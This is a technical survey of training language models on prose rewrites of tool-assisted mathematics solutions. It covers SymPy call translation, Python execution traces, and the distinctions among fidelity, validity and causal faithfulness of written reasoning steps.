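# Training language models on tool-solved mathematics rewritten as prose: what carries over without the tool, and whether the written steps are true

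## Tools, written reasoning and three meanings of "faithful"

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word, part of a word or a short run of digits) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, it can write out its working and then an answer. It can also use ordinary software for part of the work, such as a Python interpreter, which runs code, or SymPy, an algebra library that manipulates equations exactly. Models usually solve more problems with the software than without it.

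Since 2023, several research groups have tried to keep that benefit without the software. They collect solutions in which a model used a tool, rewrite them as prose with the tool's work spelled out as steps, and train another model on the prose. The trained model then has to solve new problems in words alone. It may fail to get the answers, or it may get them while writing steps that are false or that had nothing to do with how it reached the answers.

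### Written reasoning and its arithmetic

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the term "chain of thought" for the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. They got models to write these steps by putting a few worked examples before each question. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Prompted for the answer alone, the model gave 27. With worked examples in the prompt, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. A model prompted to write a row of dots before its answer did about as well as one that answered at once, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

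Writing out the steps does not guarantee that they are right. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong solutions to grade-school word problems by LaMDA 137B, a Google model. In 46% of them, the reasoning was nearly correct, with only a small slip such as a calculation error or one missing step. They also read 50 solutions with the right answer, two of which had reached it by coincidence.

In arithmetic, one wrong digit ruins everything after it. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. In most errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers or got a carry wrong in a borderline column, one whose digits sum to 9 or 10. Together, these mistakes accounted for 62.9% of the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 and 92.4% of those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.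 The carry errors were roughly independent of one another. If a model errs on each borderline carry with probability *p*, it gets *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so with an error rate of 2% it has about a 74% chance of getting 15 such carries right. Because the models were asked for only the answer, this is weak evidence about a model that writes out every column, but the compounding applies to any long calculation whose steps can each fail.

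Small models matter more here because they are the usual candidates for training on rewritten solutions. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications of up to three digits by four, again with no room for working. The best got 60.8% right, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has special training in mathematics, got 50.4%. Accuracy generally fell as the number of carries rose. The wrong answers of one model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average, so they were roughly the right size but had incorrect digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) traces the difficulty to long-range dependencies, which ordinary training fails to pick up. A middle digit of a product depends on many digits far away in the text.

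Writing out the steps helps only if each step is small enough for the model. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows a very small model's attempt at 983 × 43. The model splits the product into pieces and gets the single-digit facts and the zeros right. It then has to add all the pieces in a single line (36,000 + 2,700 + 3,200 + 240 + 120 + 9 = 42,269), and it typically fails at this step. The format had no place for a running total, and two training runs that used it scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication.

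### Handing the calculation to a program

The obvious remedy is to let the model plan and a computer calculate. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write its steps as Python code, which an interpreter then ran. In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many loaves a bakery has left after it bakes 200, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and takes back 6 unsold loaves from a grocery store.

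In prose, the model wrote that 93 + 39 = 132 and that 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. A program for the same problem takes four lines:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
```

The interpreter returns 74, which is correct. The prose version makes no arithmetic errors, but it subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them. An interpreter can't prevent this mistake, since a program that subtracts the 6 will return 62 every time. Writing code may make such a mistake less likely, but the interpreter guarantees only the calculation.

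That guarantee is still very useful. Gao and colleagues made a harder version of the same kind of test by replacing one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 23.1% for prose solutions, but only from 72.0% to 61.2% for programs. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model wrote nearly the same reasoning for the large numbers as for the small ones, so the errors in those cases came from the arithmetic rather than the method.

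A single program suits problems that a model can plan in full before calculating anything. *ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model alternate between reasoning in words and running programs, a format named tool-integrated reasoning. The model writes some reasoning *r*₁, then a program *a*₁, receives the output *o*₁, and continues in this way until it has an answer. The full record, *r*₁*a*₁*o*₁…*r*ₙ, is a tool trace. For instance, suppose two circles of radius 1 touch each other, and the question is how many circles of radius 3 touch both. A model can reason in words that if such a circle lies outside both, its centre is 4 away from each of their centres. It then passes x² + y² = 16 and (x − 2)² + y² = 16 to SymPy, gets back x = 1 and y = ±√15, and returns to words for the remaining cases.

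The written reasoning and the programs both contribute to accuracy. When Gou and colleagues removed the written reasoning from their 7-billion-parameter code model and kept the programs, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, dropped from 44.6% to 36.8%.

Programs are also short. Lin and Xu (2025) point out in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that a loop over ten million candidates takes a few dozen tokens, while prose that checks them one by one needs text for each. They also prove that a tool widens the set of solutions a model can reach with any reasonable probability. The proof uses a function with random *m*-bit outputs, which a model without the tool can only guess, succeeding with probability 2⁻ᵐ. Nobody would expect prose to compute a random function, so the argument from length matters more for ordinary mathematics.

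### Teacher, student and the training loss

Gou and colleagues trained smaller open models (the students) to imitate text produced by GPT-4 (the teacher). GPT-4 solved problems with tools, and the researchers kept about 16,000 traces that ended in the right answer as training text.

The learning step is supervised fine-tuning. It starts from a model that can already write and adjusts its parameters θ so that it predicts the example texts better. For a problem *x* and an example solution made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*_T, training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the solution:

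$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, the student assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the example. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the total loss over all the examples.

The formula doesn't account for whether the text is true. If an example contains "93 + 39 = 122", the student lowers its loss by making 122 more likely, just as it would with the correct answer, 132. Any assurance that the steps are right therefore has to come from whoever prepares the text. Filtering by final answer, as Gou and colleagues did, gives some assurance, but it lets through flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, as Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) observe in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*.

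The formula also doesn't account for how the student arrives at a token. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) illustrates this with arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around and −1 becomes 96. The training text reads 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. A model could get the 96 from the written middle step, or it could ignore that step and compute 96 from the original expression. Both methods reach zero loss on error-free text.

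In ToRA, Gou and colleagues trained the student on the reasoning and the programs but left the tool's outputs out of the loss, using them only as context. When the solutions are rewritten as prose, those outputs become part of the text the student learns to imitate, so it must produce results, such as √15, that SymPy used to supply.

### Why remove the tool

The first groups to rewrite tool use as prose worked on images, and they did it mostly because running the tools is slow. A program that answers a question about a photograph may have to load an object detector, a depth estimator and other models, and each adds delay. In *Visual Program Distillation*, Hu, Stretcu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write up to five programs per question, ran them, and kept one that gave the right answer. A language model then turned the record of the run into a prose explanation, and a vision-language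 model learned to produce both the answer and the explanation. The larger of the models trained this way scored 76.6% on complex counting questions, against 75.4% for the same model trained without the explanations. The gain was small, but the model needed none of the tools, and it was more accurate than the programs it had learned from on the four benchmarks where the researchers compared them.

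The idea reached mathematics in 2025, when Huang, Hu and colleagues, in *Distilling Tool Knowledge into Language Models via Back-Translated Traces*, had language models rewrite SymPy calls as worked steps. On a sample of 50 of the hardest intermediate algebra problems in MATH, access to the tools raised the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 20% to 36%. They wanted to keep this benefit but remove the tools because, they say, tools complicate deployment and some restricted environments do not allow them. The same year, Jung and colleagues instead put recorded runs of Python programs into words, mainly to produce reasoning text with fewer mistakes.

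Saving compute seems a weaker reason to train a model to work without tools in mathematics than in vision, since a Python interpreter uses little compute compared with the language model that calls it. The remaining reasons are that some settings restrict tool use and that people may want the model itself to have the ability. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, notes that reliance on tools has increasingly overshadowed research on what models can calculate unaided.

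Work on images suggests that much can carry over without the tool. In *SpatialCLI*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a model that scored 29.3% on a spatial reasoning test. After training, it scored 84.6% with tools, and a version trained on prose accounts of its own successful tool use still scored 73.8% without them. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) describes tools as a temporary scaffold. During training with tools, their measured usefulness peaked early and then shrank while the model's score kept rising, perhaps because the model was absorbing part of what they supplied. Neither result transfers directly to algebra. Prose can simply report a depth estimator's reading of a picture, but getting from an equation to its solution takes steps that someone has to write.

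### Three meanings of "faithful"

Hu and colleagues call their explanations faithful, and Jung and colleagues instruct their rewriting model to reflect the run's exact values "faithfully". Both mean that the prose matches what the program did. Researchers who study explanations use the word differently. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that also warns against confusing faithfulness with giving a correct argument for the task. Even in this second sense, Wang and colleagues find no consensus on what counts as faithful reasoning, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that different measures of it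 disagree on the same data.

Using a separate word for each meaning avoids most of the confusion. *Fidelity* means that a rewrite agrees with the computation it was based on. *Validity* means that the written steps correctly derive the answer from the problem. *Causal faithfulness* means that the steps accurately describe what produced the model's answer. The bakery sum is enough to show how the three differ.

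If a program wrongly subtracts the 6 returned loaves and gets 62, a rewrite that reports 132 sold and 62 left has perfect fidelity but is invalid. *FaithformBench* (2026), which concerns the translation of reasoning steps into formal logic, likewise allows a translation to be faithful to an invalid step.

The correct program computes 200 − 132 = 68 and then 68 + 6 = 74. If the rewrite instead adds the returned loaves first, 200 + 6 = 206, and then subtracts 132 to reach 74, every step is valid. It still fails on fidelity, because 206 appears nowhere in the run, but this failure is harmless. A rewrite that contains the step 93 + 39 = 122 and still ends at 74 fails on both validity and fidelity, yet a check of the final answer would pass it.

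Causal faithfulness is a property of the student, and it can't be judged from the written solution alone. Suppose the student writes 132, 68 and 74, all correct. Someone then changes the 132 to 122, deletes everything after it and lets the student continue. If the student now writes 78 and answers 84, its answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 74, the written 132 did not determine the answer, and the student did not reach its answer through the solution it wrote, even though that solution was valid. A wrong solution can also be causally faithful, as when the student misses the carry on its own, writes 122 and uses it to reach 84.

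Not all papers separate these meanings in the same way. Wang and colleagues call reasoning perfectly faithful only if the answer depends on the written step and the step is correct, which combines causal faithfulness with validity. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) treat the two separately in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They train small models on synthetic word problems whose steps a program can check exactly, and they state that their experiments do not measure whether the written steps record the computation that produced the answer. They add that an invalid solution does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

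## Rewriting symbolic tool calls as worked steps

Huang and colleagues use four roles to turn tool use into prose. A Solver works through a problem using SymPy. A Translator replaces each SymPy call with worked steps, and a Judge compares the result of those steps with SymPy's. A Rephraser then merges everything into a single solution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini fills all four roles in making the training text, with different instructions for each.

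In their running example, two circles of radius 1 touch each other, and the problem is to count the circles of radius 3 that touch both.

### Solving with a fixed set of tools

The Solver chooses from 26 ready-made functions and supplies their inputs, whereas the models in ToRA write their own programs. Each function is a few lines of Python around a SymPy command. Some factor expressions or solve equations and inequalities, and others handle calculus or matrices. Huang and colleagues consider these functions more reliable than free-form code because they check the format of their inputs and handle errors. They also make the later rewriting easier, since each call is a small problem with a name and a written description.

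The Solver starts with a plan that lists the tools it expects to use and why. In the plan for the circles, the two small circles have their centres at (0, 0) and (2, 0). A circle of radius 3 can touch a small circle from outside, with their centres 3 + 1 = 4 apart, or enclose it while touching it, with their centres 3 − 1 = 2 apart. Two possibilities for each small circle make four cases.

The Solver then carries out the plan step by step. After each step it comments on the result, revises the plan and picks the next action, which can be another call or more reasoning in words. It can retry a failed call up to five times, with 30 seconds for each attempt, and it has to reach an answer within 15 steps. In the circle problem it makes four calls, one for each case:

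| Distance to (0, 0) | Distance to (2, 0) | Equations for the centre (x, y) | SymPy's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | x² + y² = 16 and (x − 2)² + y² = 16 | (1, √15), (1, −√15) |
| 4 | 2 | x² + y² = 16 and (x − 2)² + y² = 4 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | 4 | x² + y² = 4 and (x − 2)² + y² = 16 | (−2, 0) |
| 2 | 2 | x² + y² = 4 and (x − 2)² + y² = 4 | (1, √3), (1, −√3) |

That makes 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 circles, which is the right answer. The two middle cases are easy to miss. In each, the large circle encloses one small circle and lies outside the other, touching both at (1, 0), where the small circles meet.

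The tools helped GPT-4o-mini most in intermediate algebra, where accuracy rose from 20% to 36%, as already reported. Huang and colleagues ran the same comparison in five other subjects, again with 50 of the hardest MATH problems in each. Precalculus rose from 18% to 28%, algebra from 70% to 80%, number theory from 54% to 62% and prealgebra from 58% to 66%. Counting and probability rose only from 50% to 54%, probably because the toolkit is of little use there. Across all six subjects, correct answers increased from 135 to 163. Fifty problems per subject is a small sample (the gain in counting and probability is two problems), but accuracy rose in every subject.

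Even with the tools, the model got 68 of the 100 problems in intermediate algebra and precalculus wrong. Sometimes it misused a tool, for instance by giving SymPy an angle in degrees instead of radians. At other times the tool itself failed, and worked steps can succeed in some of these cases. SymPy returned no exact real root for 9x³ − 20x = 8√2, and the model could not finish the problem. By hand, the substitution x = a√2 turns this equation into 9a³ − 10a − 4 = 0, which factors as (3a + 2)(3a² − 2a − 2) = 0.

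### Which solutions survive

For the training text, Huang and colleagues gave the Solver about 25,000 problems from existing collections, after removing any that shared ten consecutive words with a test question. They kept only the traces with correct final answers, which left 11,600, or about 46%.

The filter presumably removes more of the hard problems than the easy ones, so the student sees mostly problems that GPT-4.1-mini could solve with SymPy. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of the same 25,000 problems GPT-4.1-mini solves without the tools, so it is unclear how many of the 11,600 it would have solved anyway. GPT-4o-mini's gains suggest that SymPy added some problems to the collection, but those gains come from a different model and harder problems.

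### Replacing a call with steps

With its arithmetic simplified, the first call in the circle problem looks like this:

```
solve_nonlinear_system
  equations:  x**2 + y**2 - 16
              (x-2)**2 + y**2 - 16
  unknowns:   x, y
  result:     (1, sqrt(15)), (1, -sqrt(15))
```

SymPy sets each expression equal to zero. The record contains only the equations and their solutions, so a student trained on it would have to learn to produce the solutions directly from the equations.

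The Translator has to fill this gap. It receives the name of the function, its description and the inputs, and Huang and colleagues instruct it to solve the problem step by step, with every calculation shown and no code. For this function, the description states that it solves a system of nonlinear equations and then explains the format of the inputs and the result. The Translator does not receive SymPy's answer. Nor does it see the rest of the trace, so it has no way of telling that the problem is about circles of radius 3. For the first call, its steps come down to this:

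$$
\begin{aligned}
x^2 + y^2 &= 16, \qquad (x-2)^2 + y^2 = 16 \\
x^2 - (x-2)^2 &= 0 \qquad \text{(subtract the second from the first)} \\
4x - 4 &= 0, \qquad \text{so } x = 1 \\
1 + y^2 &= 16, \qquad \text{so } y = \pm\sqrt{15}
\end{aligned}
$$

The steps for the second call are more roundabout. The Translator subtracts the equations, finds (4, 0) and checks it. It then looks for other solutions by repeating the subtraction, and reaches the same point. Finally, it treats the two equations as circles of radius 4 and 2 whose centres are 2 apart, and notes that such circles touch at exactly one point. It gives the answer as a line of JSON, a data format, because the function is described as returning its result that way.

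The Judge compares the Translator's final answer with SymPy's result and accepts the steps only if the two are mathematically equivalent, even if their formats differ. The Translator was not given SymPy's result, so it could not write its steps to fit it. Agreement is therefore evidence that the steps are sound, though not proof, since two mistakes can cancel out.

If the answers differ, the Translator tries again, up to three times. If every attempt fails, Huang and colleagues leave the original call in the trace. Discarding every trace with a failed call could lose many traces, since each can contain up to 15 calls. If the Translator succeeded on 90% of calls, independently of one another, only about 21% of traces with 15 calls would have every call rewritten.

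This check treats SymPy's result as the correct answer, but SymPy is not always reliable. According to *Solveset*, the documentation page for SymPy's newer equation solvers, computer algebra systems rely on heuristic algorithms, and it is usually very hard to guarantee that they are right in every case. The page gives the example of sin x = 0, for which SymPy's older solve command returns only 0 and π, although every whole multiple of π is a solution. The toolkit's function for single equations uses that older command, so a Translator that correctly lists all the solutions would not match SymPy's result, while one that gives only 0 and π would.

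### Merging the steps into one solution

The Translator writes the steps for each call in isolation, so they do not fit together when pasted into the trace. The Rephraser receives the Solver's plan and comments, the calls, and the Translator's steps, and writes a single continuous solution. Huang and colleagues tell it not to mention SymPy or code.

The merged solution to the circles problem sets up the coordinates once and states that the distance from the new centre to each small circle's centre must be 2 or 4. It then works through the four cases, using the same short subtraction in each, and collects the six centres. It omits the second search for solutions from the case with the centre at (4, 0), along with the comparison of radii and the JSON, and nothing in it shows that a program solved the equations.

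The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, learns to imitate this text. Where the Translator failed on a call, the Rephraser has only the inputs and the result. It can state the result without explanation or write its own derivation, which the Judge will not have compared with anything.

### How SymPy solves the same equations

The toolkit's solve_nonlinear_system converts the equations from text into SymPy expressions, passes them to SymPy's nonlinsolve command, and converts the result back into text. The solving method is inside nonlinsolve, and neither the Solver nor the Translator is shown any of it.

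According to *Non Linear Equation Solver*, a page on the SymPy project's wiki, nonlinsolve first identifies the type of system. If all the equations are polynomials, it uses a Gröbner basis to determine whether they have no common solutions, finitely many or infinitely many. A Gröbner basis is a second set of polynomials with the same common solutions as the first. If there are finitely many solutions and the variables are suitably ordered, one polynomial in the basis contains only one variable, so it can be solved on its own and its roots substituted into the others. For linear equations, finding a Gröbner basis amounts to Gaussian elimination, the standard method of adding and subtracting multiples of equations.

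When a system has finitely many solutions, nonlinsolve passes it to another routine. The source code of an early SymPy release has a special case for two equations of degree at most 2 in two unknowns, which covers all four circle systems. This special case computes a Gröbner basis, solves the polynomial that contains only the last variable, and substitutes each root into the other polynomial.

This is simple enough to do by hand for the first call. Let f = x² + y² − 16 and g = (x − 2)² + y² − 16. Both contain x² as their leading term, so subtracting one from the other removes it: f − g = 4x − 4, or x − 1 after division by 4. The polynomial f can now be written with x − 1 as a factor of one part:

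$$
x^2 + y^2 - 16 = (x+1)(x-1) + (y^2 - 15)
$$

The remainder, y² − 15, contains only y. The Gröbner basis is therefore x − 1 and y² − 15. SymPy finds y = ±√15 from the second polynomial, takes x = 1 from the first, and returns the two pairs.

Here the prose is close to what the program does. Both subtract one equation from the other, and the main difference is that the Translator finds x before y. But the Translator had no information about Gröbner bases or the order in which SymPy solves for the variables. The methods are similar because the equations are so easy that most methods begin with the same subtraction.

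A slightly harder system pulls them apart. SymPy's documentation for nonlinsolve uses the pair xy = 1 and 4x² + y² = 5. A student would probably replace y with 1/x and multiply out to get 4x⁴ − 5x² + 1 = 0. This gives x² = 1 or x² = 1/4, and each value of y follows from y = 1/x. The Gröbner basis for the same system is

$$
4x + y^3 - 5y \qquad \text{and} \qquad y^4 - 5y^2 + 4.
$$

The second polynomial gives y = ±1 and y = ±2, and the first then gives x = (5y − y³)/4. For y = 2, x = (10 − 8)/4 = 1/2. Both routes give the same four solutions, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1/2, 2) and (−1/2, −2), but hardly anyone working by hand would calculate x from a cubic when x = 1/y is available. If the Translator took the student's route, the Judge would correctly accept it because every step is valid, but the steps would be a poor description of what SymPy did.

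The size of the gap between the tool's method and the written steps depends on the tool. According to its documentation, SymPy solves systems of linear equations by Gauss–Jordan elimination, which a textbook might well use too. The gap is much larger for integration. *Computing Integrals using Meijer G-Functions* describes one of the library's algorithms, which rewrites the integrand in terms of Meijer G-functions, a very general family that includes many familiar functions as special cases. The algorithm then applies a theorem about integrals of these functions and converts the answer back into ordinary notation. A language model asked to integrate step by step would almost certainly use substitution or integration by parts instead.

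Worked steps can also be longer than the tool call they replace. The *Integrals* page of SymPy's documentation gives the integral of x²eˣ cos x as an example. It can be done by hand with repeated integration by parts, which the page describes as extremely tedious, but SymPy needs only a single command. A prose version has to include every repetition, and the student can later make a mistake in any of them.

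### Where the written steps come from

The Judge checks fidelity only at the end of each call. The prose has to reach SymPy's result, but the steps before it don't have to follow SymPy's own calculation. GPT-4.1-mini writes those steps in the style of the school and university mathematics it was trained on.

Another solution that Huang and colleagues print in full shows this more clearly. The problem asks for the remainder when 2022 to the power 2023²⁰²⁴ is divided by 19. The exponent has more than 6,000 digits. The finished solution first reduces 2022 to 8, its remainder on division by 19. By Fermat's little theorem, 8¹⁸ leaves a remainder of 1, so only the exponent's remainder on division by 18 matters. That remainder is 13, and 8¹³ leaves a remainder of 8, which is the answer. The argument is correct, but the toolkit has no function for remainders, so the number theory most likely came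 from the language model, with SymPy helping at most with the arithmetic.

Huang and colleagues describe their method as distilling tool knowledge into a language model, which is fair in one respect. SymPy helps the Solver reach correct answers, and checking against its results removes many derivations in which the Translator made a mistake. The student therefore learns from better text than GPT-4.1-mini would have produced with no check on its algebra. But a call gets a checked translation only if GPT-4.1-mini can solve the small problem in words within a few attempts. When SymPy can do something the model cannot, the Translator is likely to fail, and the call stays in the trace with no worked steps. The student can therefore learn from the checked steps mostly algebra that the teacher could already do unaided, at least some of the time. Huang and colleagues found that the Translator's success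 varied from tool to tool, as one would expect if some calls were beyond it.

For a student model that will work without SymPy, a short, valid textbook derivation is probably still more useful to train on than an accurate account of the library's internals. The student has to carry out the steps in words, and 4x − 4 = 0 is far easier to write than the intermediate polynomials of a large Gröbner basis. However, a reader can't learn from the derivation how SymPy solved the problem, and the student's later success would not show that it had learned SymPy's methods.

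A rewrite can describe the tool's method only if there is a record of that method, and SymPy seldom provides one. Its documentation lists step-by-step solutions as still under development. One exception is a debugging mode that prints the rules SymPy applied to compute a Laplace transform, a technique for solving differential equations. Ordinary Python programs are easier to follow because each line changes a few variables, and another program can record their values during the run. Jung and colleagues give their rewriting model this kind of record, so it can follow the program's steps instead of inventing a route to the same answer.

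## Describing a recorded program run in words

Jung and colleagues start with finished Python programs instead of a model's tool calls. The programs come from a collection of educational code and cover logic puzzles, mathematics, scientific calculations and simulated systems. An earlier project had used a language model to write a question and sample inputs for each program. Jung and colleagues run the program on an input under Snoop, a debugging tool that logs each line as it executes, every function call and returned value, and every change in a variable. The language model Qwen3-32B then turns this log, called an execution trace, into prose.

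They tell the model to use the exact values from the trace, write no code, and pretend that it never received the trace and is working through the program on its own. Before the rewriting, they discard programs that use random numbers, runs that crash or last more than five seconds, and traces longer than 300 lines. This leaves about 15,000 examples.

Earlier models were also trained on the intermediate states of programs. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) cites 2021 work by Nye and colleagues, whose models learned to predict the values a program computes and the lines it executes. Jung and colleagues rewrite the trace as prose because, they argue, its format is so unlike ordinary written reasoning that training on it directly could make a model worse at other problems.

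### Euclid's algorithm as code, trace and prose

Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. It divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the smaller number and the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is 0. In Python, where `a % b` is the remainder when a is divided by b, this takes four lines:

```
1  def gcd(a, b):
2      while b != 0:
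3          a, b = b, a % b
4      return a
```

A run on 252 and 198, in a simpler layout than Snoop's, leaves this trace:

```
call gcd                    a = 252, b = 198
line 2   while b != 0
line 3   a, b = b, a % b    a = 198, b = 54
line 2   while b != 0
line 3   a, b = b, a % b    a = 54,  b = 36
line 2   while b != 0
line 3   a, b = b, a % b    a = 36,  b = 18
line 2   while b != 0
line 3   a, b = b, a % b    a = 18,  b = 0
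line 2   while b != 0
line 4   return a           returns 18
```

A rewrite could read:

> Dividing 252 by 198 gives 252 = 1 × 198 + 54. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 54, so the problem reduces to 198 and 54. Next, 198 = 3 × 54 + 36, then 54 = 1 × 36 + 18, and then 36 = 2 × 18 + 0. The last remainder is 0, so the greatest common divisor is 18.

The remainders 54, 36, 18 and 0 come from the trace. Huang and colleagues' Translator had to compute such values itself, whereas a model with a trace only has to copy them, so its text can include results that it would get wrong unaided. The recorded remainders would be just as reliable if the inputs had 20 digits each.

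Jung and colleagues show the benefit of the trace with a program that lists every ordering of the letters h, r and f. When the same model followed the code without a trace, it got one of the six orderings wrong in the middle of its solution, although its final list was correct. The solution written from the trace has all six right throughout.

The Euclid rewrite also contains material that isn't in the trace. The program computes remainders but never the quotients 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the writing model has to add them. They help a student model, which can get from 198 to 36 more easily by first computing 3 × 54 = 162 than in one step. But the writing model can get them wrong. A rewrite containing 198 = 2 × 54 + 36 would keep every recorded value and still be false. The writing model also adds the remark about common divisors, which explains why the method works.

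A trace is also only as detailed as the lines it records. If a program calls SymPy to solve an equation, a trace of the program's own lines will contain the call and the roots, but not the steps SymPy took between them. The writing model then has to invent those steps, much as the Translator did, except that the writing model already has the answer.

### How much of the run to keep

Euclid's algorithm needs only four rounds for 252 and 198, but many programs loop thousands of times. Other groups have handled these long runs in different ways. Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, want a model to predict the output of its own code so that it can find faulty programs without running them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and Zhang, Liao and colleagues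 (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, hope to improve reasoning more broadly, including in mathematics.

| | What they record | Limit on length | What the writing model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Every line, call, returned value and changed variable | 300 lines of trace | Question, input and trace |
| Maimon and colleagues | Variables after every line | 10,000 events or 1 MB of trace | Code, input and trace |
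| Zhang and colleagues | Values printed at selected points | 20 printed lines | Question, answer, code and printed lines |
| Chen and colleagues | Intermediate states, used only for checking | 8,000 tokens of prose | Question and code |

Maimon and colleagues keep most of the run in the trace and let the writing model decide what to shorten. They build on *CWM*, by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), which lists two advantages of prose over a structured log: prose can skip repetitive parts of a loop, and it can explain what a step means, for example that an operation keeps a data structure in the right order.

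Maimon and colleagues print examples of both good and bad summaries. One program multiplies each number from 1 to 10 by 1.25 and then by 100. The prose works through the first three and lists the other seven results, which loses nothing of value. Another program finds the largest sum of consecutive entries in the list 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. After two rounds, the prose covers the remaining three together and wrongly describes the stored value as having grown by 1 each time, when it had stayed at 1. The final answer is correct, so the example passed their filter, which compares only the program's output.

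In another of their samples, a single line of code does several calculations, and the trace records only the result, 6. The prose divides the line into a subtraction, a multiplication, a rounding, an addition and a truncation, and includes a comment that the rounding "may not be consistent with the code". A line-by-line trace can't show whether it is, because it doesn't record the values computed within a line.

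Zhang and colleagues record much less. They take programs that passed the tests of Codeforces, a programming competition site, and have a language model add print statements at the 5 to 15 most informative points. These might come after a list is sorted, when the best result so far changes, or just before the answer. The added statements must not change anything else, so deleting their output leaves exactly what the original program prints. The writing model then selects useful checkpoints and fills in the reasoning between them.

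A shorter record leaves more for the writing model to calculate. The instructions forbid printing on every pass through an innermost loop, and Euclid's algorithm has only one loop, so a record that follows this rule might contain just 252, 198 and 18. The writing model could read the method from the code, but it would have to calculate 54 and 36 itself. In *StepCodeReasoner* (2026), by contrast, the student alternates between reasoning and predicting the next printed value, so the checkpoints remain visible in what it writes.

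Chen and colleagues give the writing model the code and two worked examples written by people, but no record of the run. The model traces the program on its own and makes five attempts at each problem. They then compare the states in each attempt with a log of the real run and discard attempts that disagree. For mathematics problems, which supply about 1.17 million of their 2.6 million examples, they compare only the final result. This part of their method is close to the SymPy rewriting, except that the model has a program to follow.

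Length is a problem even without a trace in the prompt. Chen and colleagues found that large inputs, especially dense graphs, often led to texts of tens of thousands of tokens, which were prone to errors. They discard texts over 8,000 tokens. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2026), reasoning about a program's run typically gets harder as the run grows longer and its changes of state become more complex. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) aims for traces of 10,000 to 15,000 characters by asking for suitable test inputs in advance. It still discards about 75% of its programs because their traces are empty or differ between three identical runs.

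Length limits also affect which methods a student encounters. Another program could find the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 by trying 198, 197, 196 and so on until it reached 18, the first number that divides both. It would test 181 candidates, with at least two logged lines for each, so the trace would exceed 300 lines and Jung and colleagues would discard it. A trace of Euclid's algorithm would be well under the limit. The limit therefore favours small inputs and efficient methods, which is probably good for a student that has to do everything in words, but it also removes problems that have no short method.

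### The program's order and the reader's

A program may work in an order that is awkward to follow in prose. In one example from Jung and colleagues, a function converts 100 to base 7 by calling itself on 14 and then on 2. It returns "2", then "20", then "202". On paper, most people would divide 100 by 7 and write down the remainder, 2, then divide 14 by 7 and write down 0, and read the digits in reverse at the end. The program calculates each of these remainders only after the next call has returned, so someone reading a literal account has to keep two unfinished calls in mind before reaching the second digit.

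The writing model can rearrange the work for the reader, but it may then stop describing the run. Jung and colleagues print a solution to a puzzle in which 17 people stand in a circle and every third person drops out until one is left. According to the comparison solution, which describes the code in detail, the program keeps a list of 17 people and deletes them one at a time, starting with 3 and 6. The solution written from the trace uses a formula instead:

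$$
J(1) = 0, \qquad J(n) = (J(n-1) + 3) \bmod n
$$

J(n) is the survivor's position in a circle of n people, counting from 0. The formula starts with a circle of one person and builds up to J(17) = 10, which is position 11 when counting from 1. This is the correct answer, while the comparison solution ends with 13. Jung and colleagues write that the formula appears in the trace, but a program that deletes people from a list would not need to compute these values. One possible explanation is that Snoop by default logs only the function it is attached to and the deletions happen in a separate function, so the trace may have contained little more than the answer.

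The formula is arguably better training text than an accurate account of the run, because it needs only 17 short calculations and no shrinking list. But it doesn't faithfully describe the run, and its accuracy can't be credited to recorded steps if the run never contained them.

### Why this program?

A trace records what a program did, but the program can be wrong, like the one that subtracts the bakery's returned loaves. Maimon and colleagues tell their writing model that the code may have bugs and that it must follow the trace anyway. This suits their goal of predicting what code actually does, but it wouldn't help a mathematics student. Zhang and colleagues' programs are less likely to be faulty because they have passed a competition's tests.

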